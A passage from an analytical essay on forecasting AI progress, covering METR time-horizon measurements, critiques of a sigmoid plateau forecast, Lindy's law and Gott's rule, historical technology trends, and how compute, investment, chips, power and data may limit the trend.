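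The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each factor here has a growth rate that starts at 1 and falls to 0 around its inflection point. With three widely spaced factors, the total falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, so the doubling time lengthens by half, then doubles, and then growth ends. The total growth rate never rises, whatever the number or spacing of the factors.

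METR's measurements show accelerating growth instead. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so AI has not shown the kind of growth the theorem describes.

The regression model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data avoids this problem because it has a 1 inside its brackets. When reasoning is new, γ2·r is small compared with 1, so even rapid improvement in r hardly affects the total. Once γ2·r is much larger than 1, the total grows almost as fast as r, on top of any growth in the base models. Growth can therefore speed up for a while before it slows. So the fitted model is compatible with the acceleration in METR's data, but the theorem is about a different formula that leaves out the 1.

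The theorem cannot establish when the plateau will occur, even for the simplified formula. It assumes that there are exactly k technologies and that each follows a sigmoid, and these assumptions already imply a plateau. The dispute is over whether a third technology will come after reasoning.

### What the Wharton team claimed

Ge and colleagues say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say the data alone cannot rule out either that or a plateau.

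The paper also lists most of the weaknesses that a critic would raise. It tests every curve on the same data used to fit it, its models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and it acknowledges that comparing the errors is unfair. Nobody has validated the assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply. The paper also notes that two components may be too few, since improvements in data, training methods and network design could each have its own curve.

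Some of the paper's wording is much firmer than this. The abstract states that the data do not support exponential growth, and the conclusion describes progress as plateauing or possibly linear. The original title was a question, but the version that appeared as a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). Its abstract still says the inflection point has already passed.

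### Measurements on the new task suite

METR had already changed its tasks by the time the Wharton paper appeared. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released on 29 January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software, which by itself changed the results only slightly.

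The new tasks produced a steeper trend. The table shows the doubling time of the horizon for each starting year.

| Task suite | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR kept the old estimates for models released before 2023. For later models, the change of tasks lowered the early estimates and raised the recent ones. The estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

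Comparing the old curve directly with the new figures is unfair. GPT-5's revised horizon exceeds the curve's 210-minute ceiling, even though the model itself had not changed. A generous correction is to raise the ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's estimate rose, to about 325 minutes. Opus 4.5 measured just below that on the new suite, at 320 minutes.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, also exceeded the corrected ceiling. METR added it on 20 February 2026 and later corrected its horizon to about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above the original ceiling and almost entirely above the corrected one. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander puts the Wharton paper first in a list of premature sigmoid forecasts because the next model released departed from its curve so quickly.

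In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in its test suite were that long, so the suite could no longer measure how much more the model could do.

By the November update from Kinniment and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was 3.6 months, according to Faisal. If a working week is 40 hours, that is 11 times the original ceiling and seven times the corrected one. The change of tasks can explain some of that gap but surely not all of it, because the previous change raised no model's estimate by more than 55%. The models did worse on new tasks that require judgment.

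The forecast from the two-part model was less specific and came closer. It had growth continuing into 2026, but with the midpoint for reasoning in June and the midpoint for base models well before that, so growth should have been slowing noticeably by the autumn unless some new technology took over. A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) shows little sign of that slowdown. It is longer than the 89 days METR had found for the period since 2024, which might suggest a mild slowdown, but the two figures come from different tasks and different sets of models. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 was also 3.6 months.

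Exponential forecasts also did badly, because they were too low. At one doubling every seven months, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour in February 2025 would have grown to about six hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours. Even forecasts that allowed for faster growth were too low. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, she considered that forecast much too conservative.

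The last two years support neither the view that a plateau had begun by 2025 nor a fixed doubling time. A forecast made in March 2025 that assumed a constant growth rate would have been too low by a factor of six or seven, though still closer to the truth than a forecast of a plateau at three and a half hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a partly independent check, because it does not depend on how long tasks take people. Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, on 11 November 2026. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best scores had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

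GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 14 points a year, the best score would have reached about 168 by November 2026, when Fable 5.2 came out. Fable 5.2 scored about 174, roughly five months ahead of that trend. The best score has risen by an average of 19 points a year since GPT-5.

These scores agree well with METR's horizons. GPT-6 Astra scored 19 points more than GPT-5, which would mean 3.8 doublings at five points per doubling. METR's horizon was 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of 3.5 doublings. METR's trend is therefore unlikely to be just an effect of adding longer tasks.

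Growth on the index has also sped up within a single company. METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and even the low end would mean faster growth at a time when the simple sigmoid predicted almost no progress.

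In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the index, on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so a record score on the index does not mean that AI has reached human level.

### How uncertain the newest horizons are

METR's time horizon estimates become less reliable as they approach the length of the longest tasks in its suite. In March 2026, after the discovery of an error in its formula, METR examined how much its results depended on the statistical method. It focused on Opus 4.6 because that model was closest to the suite's limit. The error was a penalty on steep success curves, and removing it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

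Failures on easy tasks can substantially lengthen a strong model's estimated time horizon. The standard formula gives such a model almost no chance of failing a very short task, so the fitted curve has to become shallower to account for these failures. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

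The choice of tasks affects the estimate even more. About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench problems in the new suite, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that a few tasks that happened to suit the model had a large influence on the result.

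The human task times also contain errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, or a factor of four when no person completed the task and a researcher guessed. The tasks with the longest estimates tend to be ones whose length was overestimated, so this noise probably inflates the horizons of the best models. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, although METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

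All these corrections mainly affect the newest models, so the uncorrected figures could make growth look faster than it is. On the 228 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 60 minutes in February 2025. A year later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, which implies a doubling about every 3.2 months. METR's lowest corrected figure for Opus 4.6, which excludes public tasks and adjusts for noise, is 5 hours 9 minutes. That figure implies a doubling about every five months, still faster than METR's original seven. It is also well above the ceiling of the simple Wharton curve, though slightly below that of the corrected curve. METR's critics could therefore argue that the acceleration is milder, but even the lowest figure is too high for a plateau at three and a half hours.

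Progress looks slower if a higher success rate is required. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, compared with about a fifth for the models in the first study. The wider gap could mean that reliability is lagging, but it may come largely from the formula used to estimate the horizons. With that formula, occasional failures on easy tasks lengthen the 50% horizon and shorten the 80% one, and other reasonable formulas raise the 80% horizon of recent models by up to 100%.

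### How far the trend depends on human time

Nguyen and Fithian examined the more basic assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can rise at varying rates, and used the same curve for every AI system. To test the spline, they divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The spline's predictions beat the standard method's on all 12 of their measures.

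In the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from one hour to 12. The curve's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which models could cross with little real improvement, cannot explain that growth, because all of it took place above 30 minutes. The flat stretch might help explain the earlier part of the fast growth since 2023, which began with GPT-4's horizon of about 3.5 minutes.

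Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each system's ability directly, on a scale with no fixed unit, and found that METR's horizons were almost exactly an exponential function of it (R² = 0.996). So exponential growth on METR's chart corresponds to steady growth in estimated ability. This result holds for METR's software tasks, but they cite other work that found only a weak relation between how long a task takes humans and AI success across a broad range of economic tasks.

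The warning about longer tasks applies to the newest measurements. Difficulty may not keep rising with task length in the same way beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task in the older suite. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult than day-long ones, horizons will rise sharply even if ability improves only a little. If they are much more difficult, the growth in METR's horizons will slow even if ability keeps growing as fast as before. Slower horizon growth would therefore be weak evidence of a slowdown in ability, unless the Epoch Capabilities Index slowed at the same time.

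The most recent check also concerns the human timings. METR's task lengths leave out people who gave up or failed. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, and that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%. Neither adjustment changed the doubling time much. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

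An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler says that stronger professionals may have worked on the harder tasks, though he could not test this without more data from METR. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short for an ordinary professional, and METR would be understating both the horizons of the newest models and the speed of growth. Overestimating the lengths of the longest tasks would have the opposite effect, and nobody has yet measured which error is larger.

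## What a trend's age and other technologies' histories suggest

The measurements up to December 2026 show no clear sign of a plateau, but we can't tell from them how long growth will continue. A forecaster who doesn't trust any theory of AI progress can still ask how long the trend has lasted and what happened to similar trends elsewhere. Alexander does both in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026).

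### Lindy's law

Alexander accepts that the best way to predict when a trend will level off is to understand the process behind it. He recommends Lindy's law as the default for people who don't understand that process.

He gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. If that was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be a remarkable coincidence, because you would have walked past at the very end of an enormous cycle. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

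To turn this into a formula, let a be the trend's age and T its total lifespan, and assume that we are looking at a random point in that lifespan. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least a + s, which is the same as a/T being at most a/(a + s). So

P(at least s more years) = a/(a + s)

The second geyser has a 10/70 chance of staying quiet for the next hour, so it has an 86% chance of erupting. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. The formula gives it a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. It also gives a 42% chance of an end within five years, so even on Alexander's assumptions, a bend by 2031 is nearly as likely as not.

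The chance of survival is one half when s equals a, so the median remaining life equals the trend's age. The mean remaining life is the total area under the curve a/(a + s), and that area grows without limit as s increases, so the mean is infinite. If you cap the lifespan of a seven-year-old trend, each tenfold increase in the cap adds about 16 years to the mean.

Alexander states the law as an average, and his figure depends on whether that means the mean or the median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) defines the law by the mean and shows that the probability of a lifespan T must then fall faster than 1/T². If the mean remaining life exactly equals the current age, a, the probability must fall as 1/T³, and the chance of lasting s more years is (a/(a + s))². A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, compared with 22% under the median version.

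### Gott's rule and the old dogs

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of this formula at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He reasoned that he had a 50% chance of being in the middle half of its history, in which case it would stand for another two years and eight months to 24 years. It came down 20 years later. Gott published the idea in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), using a 95% range for the remaining lifetime of 1/39 to 39 times the current age. For a seven-year-old trend, that is nine weeks to 273 years.

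The physicist Carlton Caves thinks the derivation is wrong. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) gives the example of a woman on her 50th birthday. Under Gott's formula, she has an even chance of reaching 100 and a one-in-three chance of reaching 150.

The mistake is easier to see with dogs. In a random sample, about half are in the first half of their lives, so a dog of unknown age has an even chance of living at least as long as it already has. But a 12-year-old dog is almost certainly in the second half of its life, and a puppy is probably in the first. The formula is right on average across all ages, but it is wrong for most particular ages, and a forecast about a known trend starts from a particular age.

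In 1999 Caves tried to bet Gott on this. He listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked out the six that were over ten years old. For each one, he offered to bet $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott refused. Caves reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that he would have won all six.

Gott ran his own test on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his *Nature* paper came out. He reports in *Space Longevity* that his 95% range was right for 94.55% of them. But he chose them without regard to how long they had been in office, so the result confirms only the part of the argument that Caves accepts.

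When the current age a is known, Caves starts with a prior estimate of how likely each lifespan is, rules out those shorter than a, and rescales the rest. If Q(T) is the prior chance of lasting at least T years, the chance of lasting s more years is Q(a + s)/Q(a). This matches Gott's formula only if Q(T) is proportional to 1/T. That prior has no typical lifespan, so something a day old is as likely to double its age as something a thousand years old. Caves therefore considers Gott's formula the best available choice when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, and inappropriate otherwise.

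AI progress has some outer limit. The formula gives a seven-year-old trend a 6.5% chance of lasting another century, but if time horizons doubled every four months for that long, they would grow by a factor of about 10^90. If we rule out the trend lasting more than 30 more years, its median remaining life falls from seven years to just under five, and the chance that it ends within two years rises to 27%.

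Shorter time scales, such as the time companies need to build data centres and raise money, matter more. Alexander notes that forecasters who study these inputs expect AI to keep scaling at the current rate for another few years. Anyone who knows that is no longer ignorant in Caves's sense. Gott's formula also implies that a trend's yearly risk of ending is about one divided by its age in years, so the risk falls from one in seven at seven years to one in 14 at 14. But growth that uses up money, chips or data might become more likely to end the longer it goes on.

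Alexander reasonably asks for reasons from someone who is sure that progress is about to stop. But the same default gives the trend only a one-in-three chance of lasting until 2040, so people who are confident that it will last that long also need a reason.

### When to start the clock

Lindy's law also requires a start date, and there are several candidates. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, another post on Alexander's blog, dates modern deep learning from 2010. METR's long-run trend in time horizons begins in 2019, and its faster trend begins in 2024. Using Gott's formula in December 2026, with ages rounded to whole years, gives:

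| Trend dated from | Age | Chance of ending within two years | Even chance of lasting until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 years | 11% | 2043 |
| 2019 | 8 years | 20% | 2034 |
| 2024 | 3 years | 40% | 2029 |

Alexander counted the trend's age from 2019, but his own rule implies a start of 2024. He writes that the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since it last changed. METR's doubling times put the last change around 2024, so the trend was about 2.4 years old when he wrote, with a 46% chance of changing within two years.

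That change could be a speedup or a slowdown. The one around 2024 was a speedup, and Lindy's law doesn't predict the direction of the next. If the fast trend ended and horizons went back to doubling every seven months, that would count as a bend, but the trend since 2019 would still hold and AI could still reach human level.

### Solar power and birth rates

Solar power comes second, after the Wharton forecast, on Alexander's list of forecasts that called the bend too early.

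The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra compares the solar scenarios in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) yearly outlooks with actual installations. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, his chart shows that each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then projected roughly constant installations from there. The baseline scenario in the 2018 outlook had yearly additions falling to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, pv magazine reported in *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 605 GW in 2025, nearly seven times as much, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

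A study of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 found that the agency's forecasts were mostly right about total energy demand but far too low for solar. This is strong evidence that the agency's method was bad, but weaker evidence about forecasters in general, because one organisation was making much the same mistake year after year.

Annual solar installations are now forecast to fall, although Alexander wrote in May that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA expects 547 GW of new solar in 2026, down from a revised 634 GW in 2025. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it forecast in August. Both attribute the decline mainly to China, which accounted for over 60% of the new capacity in 2025. A reform there has forced solar producers to sell at market prices, far below what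 they used to get. BloombergNEF adds that several large markets are becoming saturated, with more hours in which solar plants have to switch off.

There was some warning that solar additions would stop growing. Yearly additions grew by 32% in 2024 but only 12% in 2025, according to figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe in PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*. The IEA's 2025 outlook also forecast roughly flat additions, averaging 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. That forecast was weaker evidence of a slowdown, because the IEA had repeatedly predicted flat additions before.

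Even so, the bend came at about six times the level in the 2018 scenario for 2035. Lindy's law would have done better than the IEA. Yearly additions had been rising for roughly 12 years by 2018, so the law gives about a 60% chance that they would rise for another eight.

Extending the exponential didn't work either. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) extrapolated solar's growth to 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025, solar supplied a little over 8% of the world's electricity, which is only part of its energy use.

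Alexander's third case is United Nations projections of birth rates. In countries where the birth rate has been falling steadily, the UN repeatedly projected that the fall would slow almost at once, but the rate kept dropping. Alexander thinks South Korea's rate may have levelled off in 2025, while Colombia's and Chile's are still falling. Birth rates are a looser analogy for AI than solar power is, because a steady fall does not involve compounding growth that needs ever more inputs.

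### Airspeed and stacked S-curves

In 1976, after the airspeed record had risen for about 70 years, Gott's formula would have given even odds of another 70 years of progress. The record has stood at roughly 3,500 km/h since then.

Alexander describes the climb as three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets. Each generation improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. Many long exponential trends have this structure, known as stacked S-curves. *The real cost of sequencing* explains Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of innovations that each followed an S-curve.

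Suppose each method in a stack has a ceiling c times as high as the one before, and a new method arrives every τ years. The best available performance then grows c-fold every τ years, so it doubles every τ·(ln 2)/(ln c) years. If ceilings rise tenfold and methods arrive every three years, performance doubles about every 11 months. If methods arrive every six years instead, it doubles about every 22 months, even though each method still raises the ceiling tenfold.

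The flattening of one method is poor evidence that the whole trend is about to flatten, which weakens the argument that AI will level off because today's approach has limits. But the trend also needs a new method to arrive in time, which may not happen. The airspeed record stalled, and Alexander attributes this to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop the next generation of aircraft. Physics was not the obstacle, since the X-15, a rocket plane, flew at more than twice the present record in 1967, though rocket planes don't count towards it.

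The inflation-adjusted price of nails in the United States fell by about 90% between the late 1700s and the middle of the 20th century, as machines replaced hand forging and wire nails replaced cut ones. No comparable improvement followed, and nails have since become more expensive.

AI's methods have also come one after another. Astral Codex Ten lists six landmarks since the 1950s, half of them since 2017. To predict when such a series will end, a forecaster has to judge whether somebody will invent the next method, which is much harder than finding the limits of an existing one.

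### Studies of many technologies

Alexander chose his cases because forecasters had predicted too early that the trends would level off. A sceptic could make an equally long list of technologies that stalled, such as supersonic passenger flight. Such lists refute extreme claims, for example that a trend must level off soon because all trends do, or that it will continue because it always has. To learn how often trends continue, researchers need a large set of technologies chosen without regard to whether their trends continued.

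Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each past date, they fitted six formulas to the data available by then and compared the predictions with what happened next. One formula fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. The other five performed about equally well, and two simple ones, Moore's law and Wright's law, were among the best. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time, while in Wright's law it falls as a power of the total number of units ever produced.

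Farmer and Lafond used a similar dataset to measure how quickly forecasts go wrong. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is that year's random shock. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of the variance of the yearly shocks, is

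((m − 1)/(m − 3))·(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term arises because new shocks accumulate, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope. With data on five yearly changes, the typical forecast error is five times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead.

In more than 6,000 forecasts, errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to cluster. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though there was much less data. Trends sometimes broke, but not often enough to make extrapolation useless.

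Other work has found errors in the opposite direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison of expert forecasts with forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. Costs fell faster than all the methods predicted.

Together these studies are better evidence for extending a trend by a few years than any list of examples, but applying them to AI requires care. They measure cost rather than ability. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start would not have known which ones to drop, so the results probably make extrapolation look somewhat safer than it is.

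AI is also improving much faster than anything in the sample. Most of the technologies became 2% to 12% cheaper each year. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by an average of 57% a year, while a time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had larger random shocks. If that also holds for AI, its trend is harder to extrapolate than that of solar panels.

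Their forecasts also improved with more years of data, up to the 16 they could test properly. That favours the longer AI trend since 2019 over the shorter one since 2024. But the longer trend has recently been less accurate, with forecasts for 2026 that were much too low. AI may have had a break in its trend, which is uncommon in the cost data.

The most important reason for caution is that Moore's law and Wright's law predict progress almost equally well. Under Moore's law, technology improves as time passes, whatever anyone does, while under Wright's law it improves because people keep making more of it. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes the two laws' predictions nearly the same. The historical record therefore contains few tests of what happens to an exponential trend when the effort behind it stops growing. A forecaster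 who expects AI to follow the usual pattern is also assuming that the effort behind it will keep growing exponentially.

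## How long compute, money, data and new methods can sustain the trend

The effort behind AI has grown exponentially, as it did for most of the technologies in the historical studies. AI companies buy more chips every year, chip makers improve them, and researchers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. A forecaster who can judge how long each of these trends will continue doesn't have to rely on the shape of the progress curve.

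### Effective compute

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method achieves the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute triples with no new chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) splits the growth in effective compute over the past decade into three factors. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up, so each factor can be assigned a share of the total.

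| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (more computation per dollar) | 1.5 | 17% |
| Investment (more dollars) | 2.5 | 38% |
| Algorithms (less computation for the same result) | 3 | 45% |
| All together | 11.25 | 100% |

Genewein and colleagues round the total down to 10 and warn that the true figure could be much higher or lower. The figure for algorithms is especially uncertain. Epoch AI thinks the compute needed to reach a given ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

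AI companies need inputs that grow this fast because of scaling laws, the regular relations between the size of a training run and the quality of the resulting model. A language model's prediction error, called its loss, falls roughly as a power of compute:

loss ∝ C^(−α)

If α is 0.05, about what early studies of language models found, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, not counting the part that no amount of compute can remove. Cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase in compute. A company whose effective compute grows tenfold a year can make one such cut every year. If it added a fixed amount of compute each year instead, each cut would take ten times as long as the one before.

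### If investment stops growing

If AI companies held their spending constant, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year (1.5 × 3). On a logarithmic scale, that is 62% of the former growth rate. If time horizons follow effective compute, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 5.8 months, so progress would slow but not level off.

Algorithms might slow down too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe this with two equations:

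Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A·C is effective compute. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much that compute helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For A to grow at a constant rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so A's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of E. If training and experiments each use a fixed share of compute, and F is a power law, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

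Under this model, flat spending would slow progress more. Raw compute would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, which is 31% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale, and algorithmic progress would eventually slow by the same proportion. The table compares the possibilities, and its last column gives the time needed to go from a 40-hour horizon, about that of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, to 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year.

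| Spending and algorithms | Effective compute, yearly growth | Horizon doubles every | From 40 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 11.25× | 3.6 months | 1.7 years |
| Spending flat, algorithms improve as before | 4.5× | 5.8 months | 2.7 years |
| Spending flat, algorithms slow in proportion | 2.1× | 11.7 months | 5.5 years |
| Spending flat, algorithms stop improving | 1.5× | 21.5 months | 10 years |

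Even the last row has no upper limit. A slowdown of this kind would greatly affect whether AI reaches human level by 2030, but would have much less effect on whether it ever does.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share algorithms but differ in training compute, so the logarithm of their time horizons should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, though the gains levelled off slightly at the top. Adjusting for how well each model balanced its size against its training data raised the figure to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks rather than measuring them.

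They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI would first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI is further from reaching them when the slowdown begins.

That forecast started from the old seven-month doubling time. Going from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes only two more doublings. At the current pace, that would happen in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown, so the slowdown would delay later milestones instead.

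The faster pace since 2024 is also hard to explain with the model. Horizons have been doubling about twice as fast as they did over the longer period, so under the model, compute growth should have roughly doubled too. But Epoch AI still describes training compute as growing about fivefold a year since 2020, so something besides the quantity of compute must have contributed.

### Experiments and algorithmic progress

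Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also includes labour, with progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this formula, doubling labour while experimental compute stays fixed makes progress 46% faster. More labour can therefore make up for some of the missing compute, and AI systems may supply much of that labour.

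There is also evidence that good ideas don't always take enormous experiments. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Even so, Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, including caps that limited developers to the compute used to train GPT-2 or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Flat spending would be a far milder limit, since companies would keep all the compute they have.

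But an improvement that takes little compute to discover may help much only in a very large training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each word, might improve efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. If the largest runs stopped growing, companies would no longer get extra gains from using old ideas at a larger scale.

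The middle two rows of the table are therefore the most plausible. Algorithmic progress would probably slow if spending slowed, though perhaps by less than Whitfill and colleagues' equations imply.

### Money, chips and power

Investment in AI computing cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for very long. Epoch AI puts yearly capital spending at hundreds of billions of dollars. Starting from $500 billion, that growth rate would take it to about $8 trillion in three years and nearly $20 trillion in four, which is about a sixth of the world's current yearly output. Investors might spend that much if AI were already earning trillions, but by then it would probably be doing a large share of human work. Investment growth should therefore slow unless AI gets close to human level before about 2030.

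Chip production is already growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year, while training compute is growing fivefold. If both trends continued, the largest runs would have to double their share of the world's new chips every year. Leading companies can do that for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. A company with an eighth of the total can double its share only three times before it is using all of it, and its competitors want those chips too. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so its share is already growing.

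Once that room runs out, training compute can grow only as fast as chip production. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and algorithms still improved threefold, horizons would double every 4.8 months instead of every 3.6. Three companies make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so a memory shortage can limit chip production even when factories could make more processors.

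Better use of existing chips eases these limits. Epoch AI found that over the past year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Power is harder to expand quickly, because power stations and grid connections can take years to build. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals that of 20 million H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20 million would need up to 14 gigawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers, though newer chips use less power for the same work. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and the work chips do per watt grows 1.5-fold a year, the chips would need about 108 gigawatts in four years, more than a fifth of average electricity use in the United States.

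Genewein and colleagues think current investment in energy and gigawatt-scale data centres makes it credible that effective compute will grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade. They consider it equally possible that progress with current methods will reach its natural limits by then.

### Human-written data

Pretraining relies heavily on human writing, and companies cannot solve a shortage of text by buying more chips. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

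A data shortage would also affect algorithmic progress if better data explains much of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models using different pairings of recipe and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 operations, newer data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer model designs for a 3.7-fold gain. The gains were mostly independent, so newer text also helped older designs.

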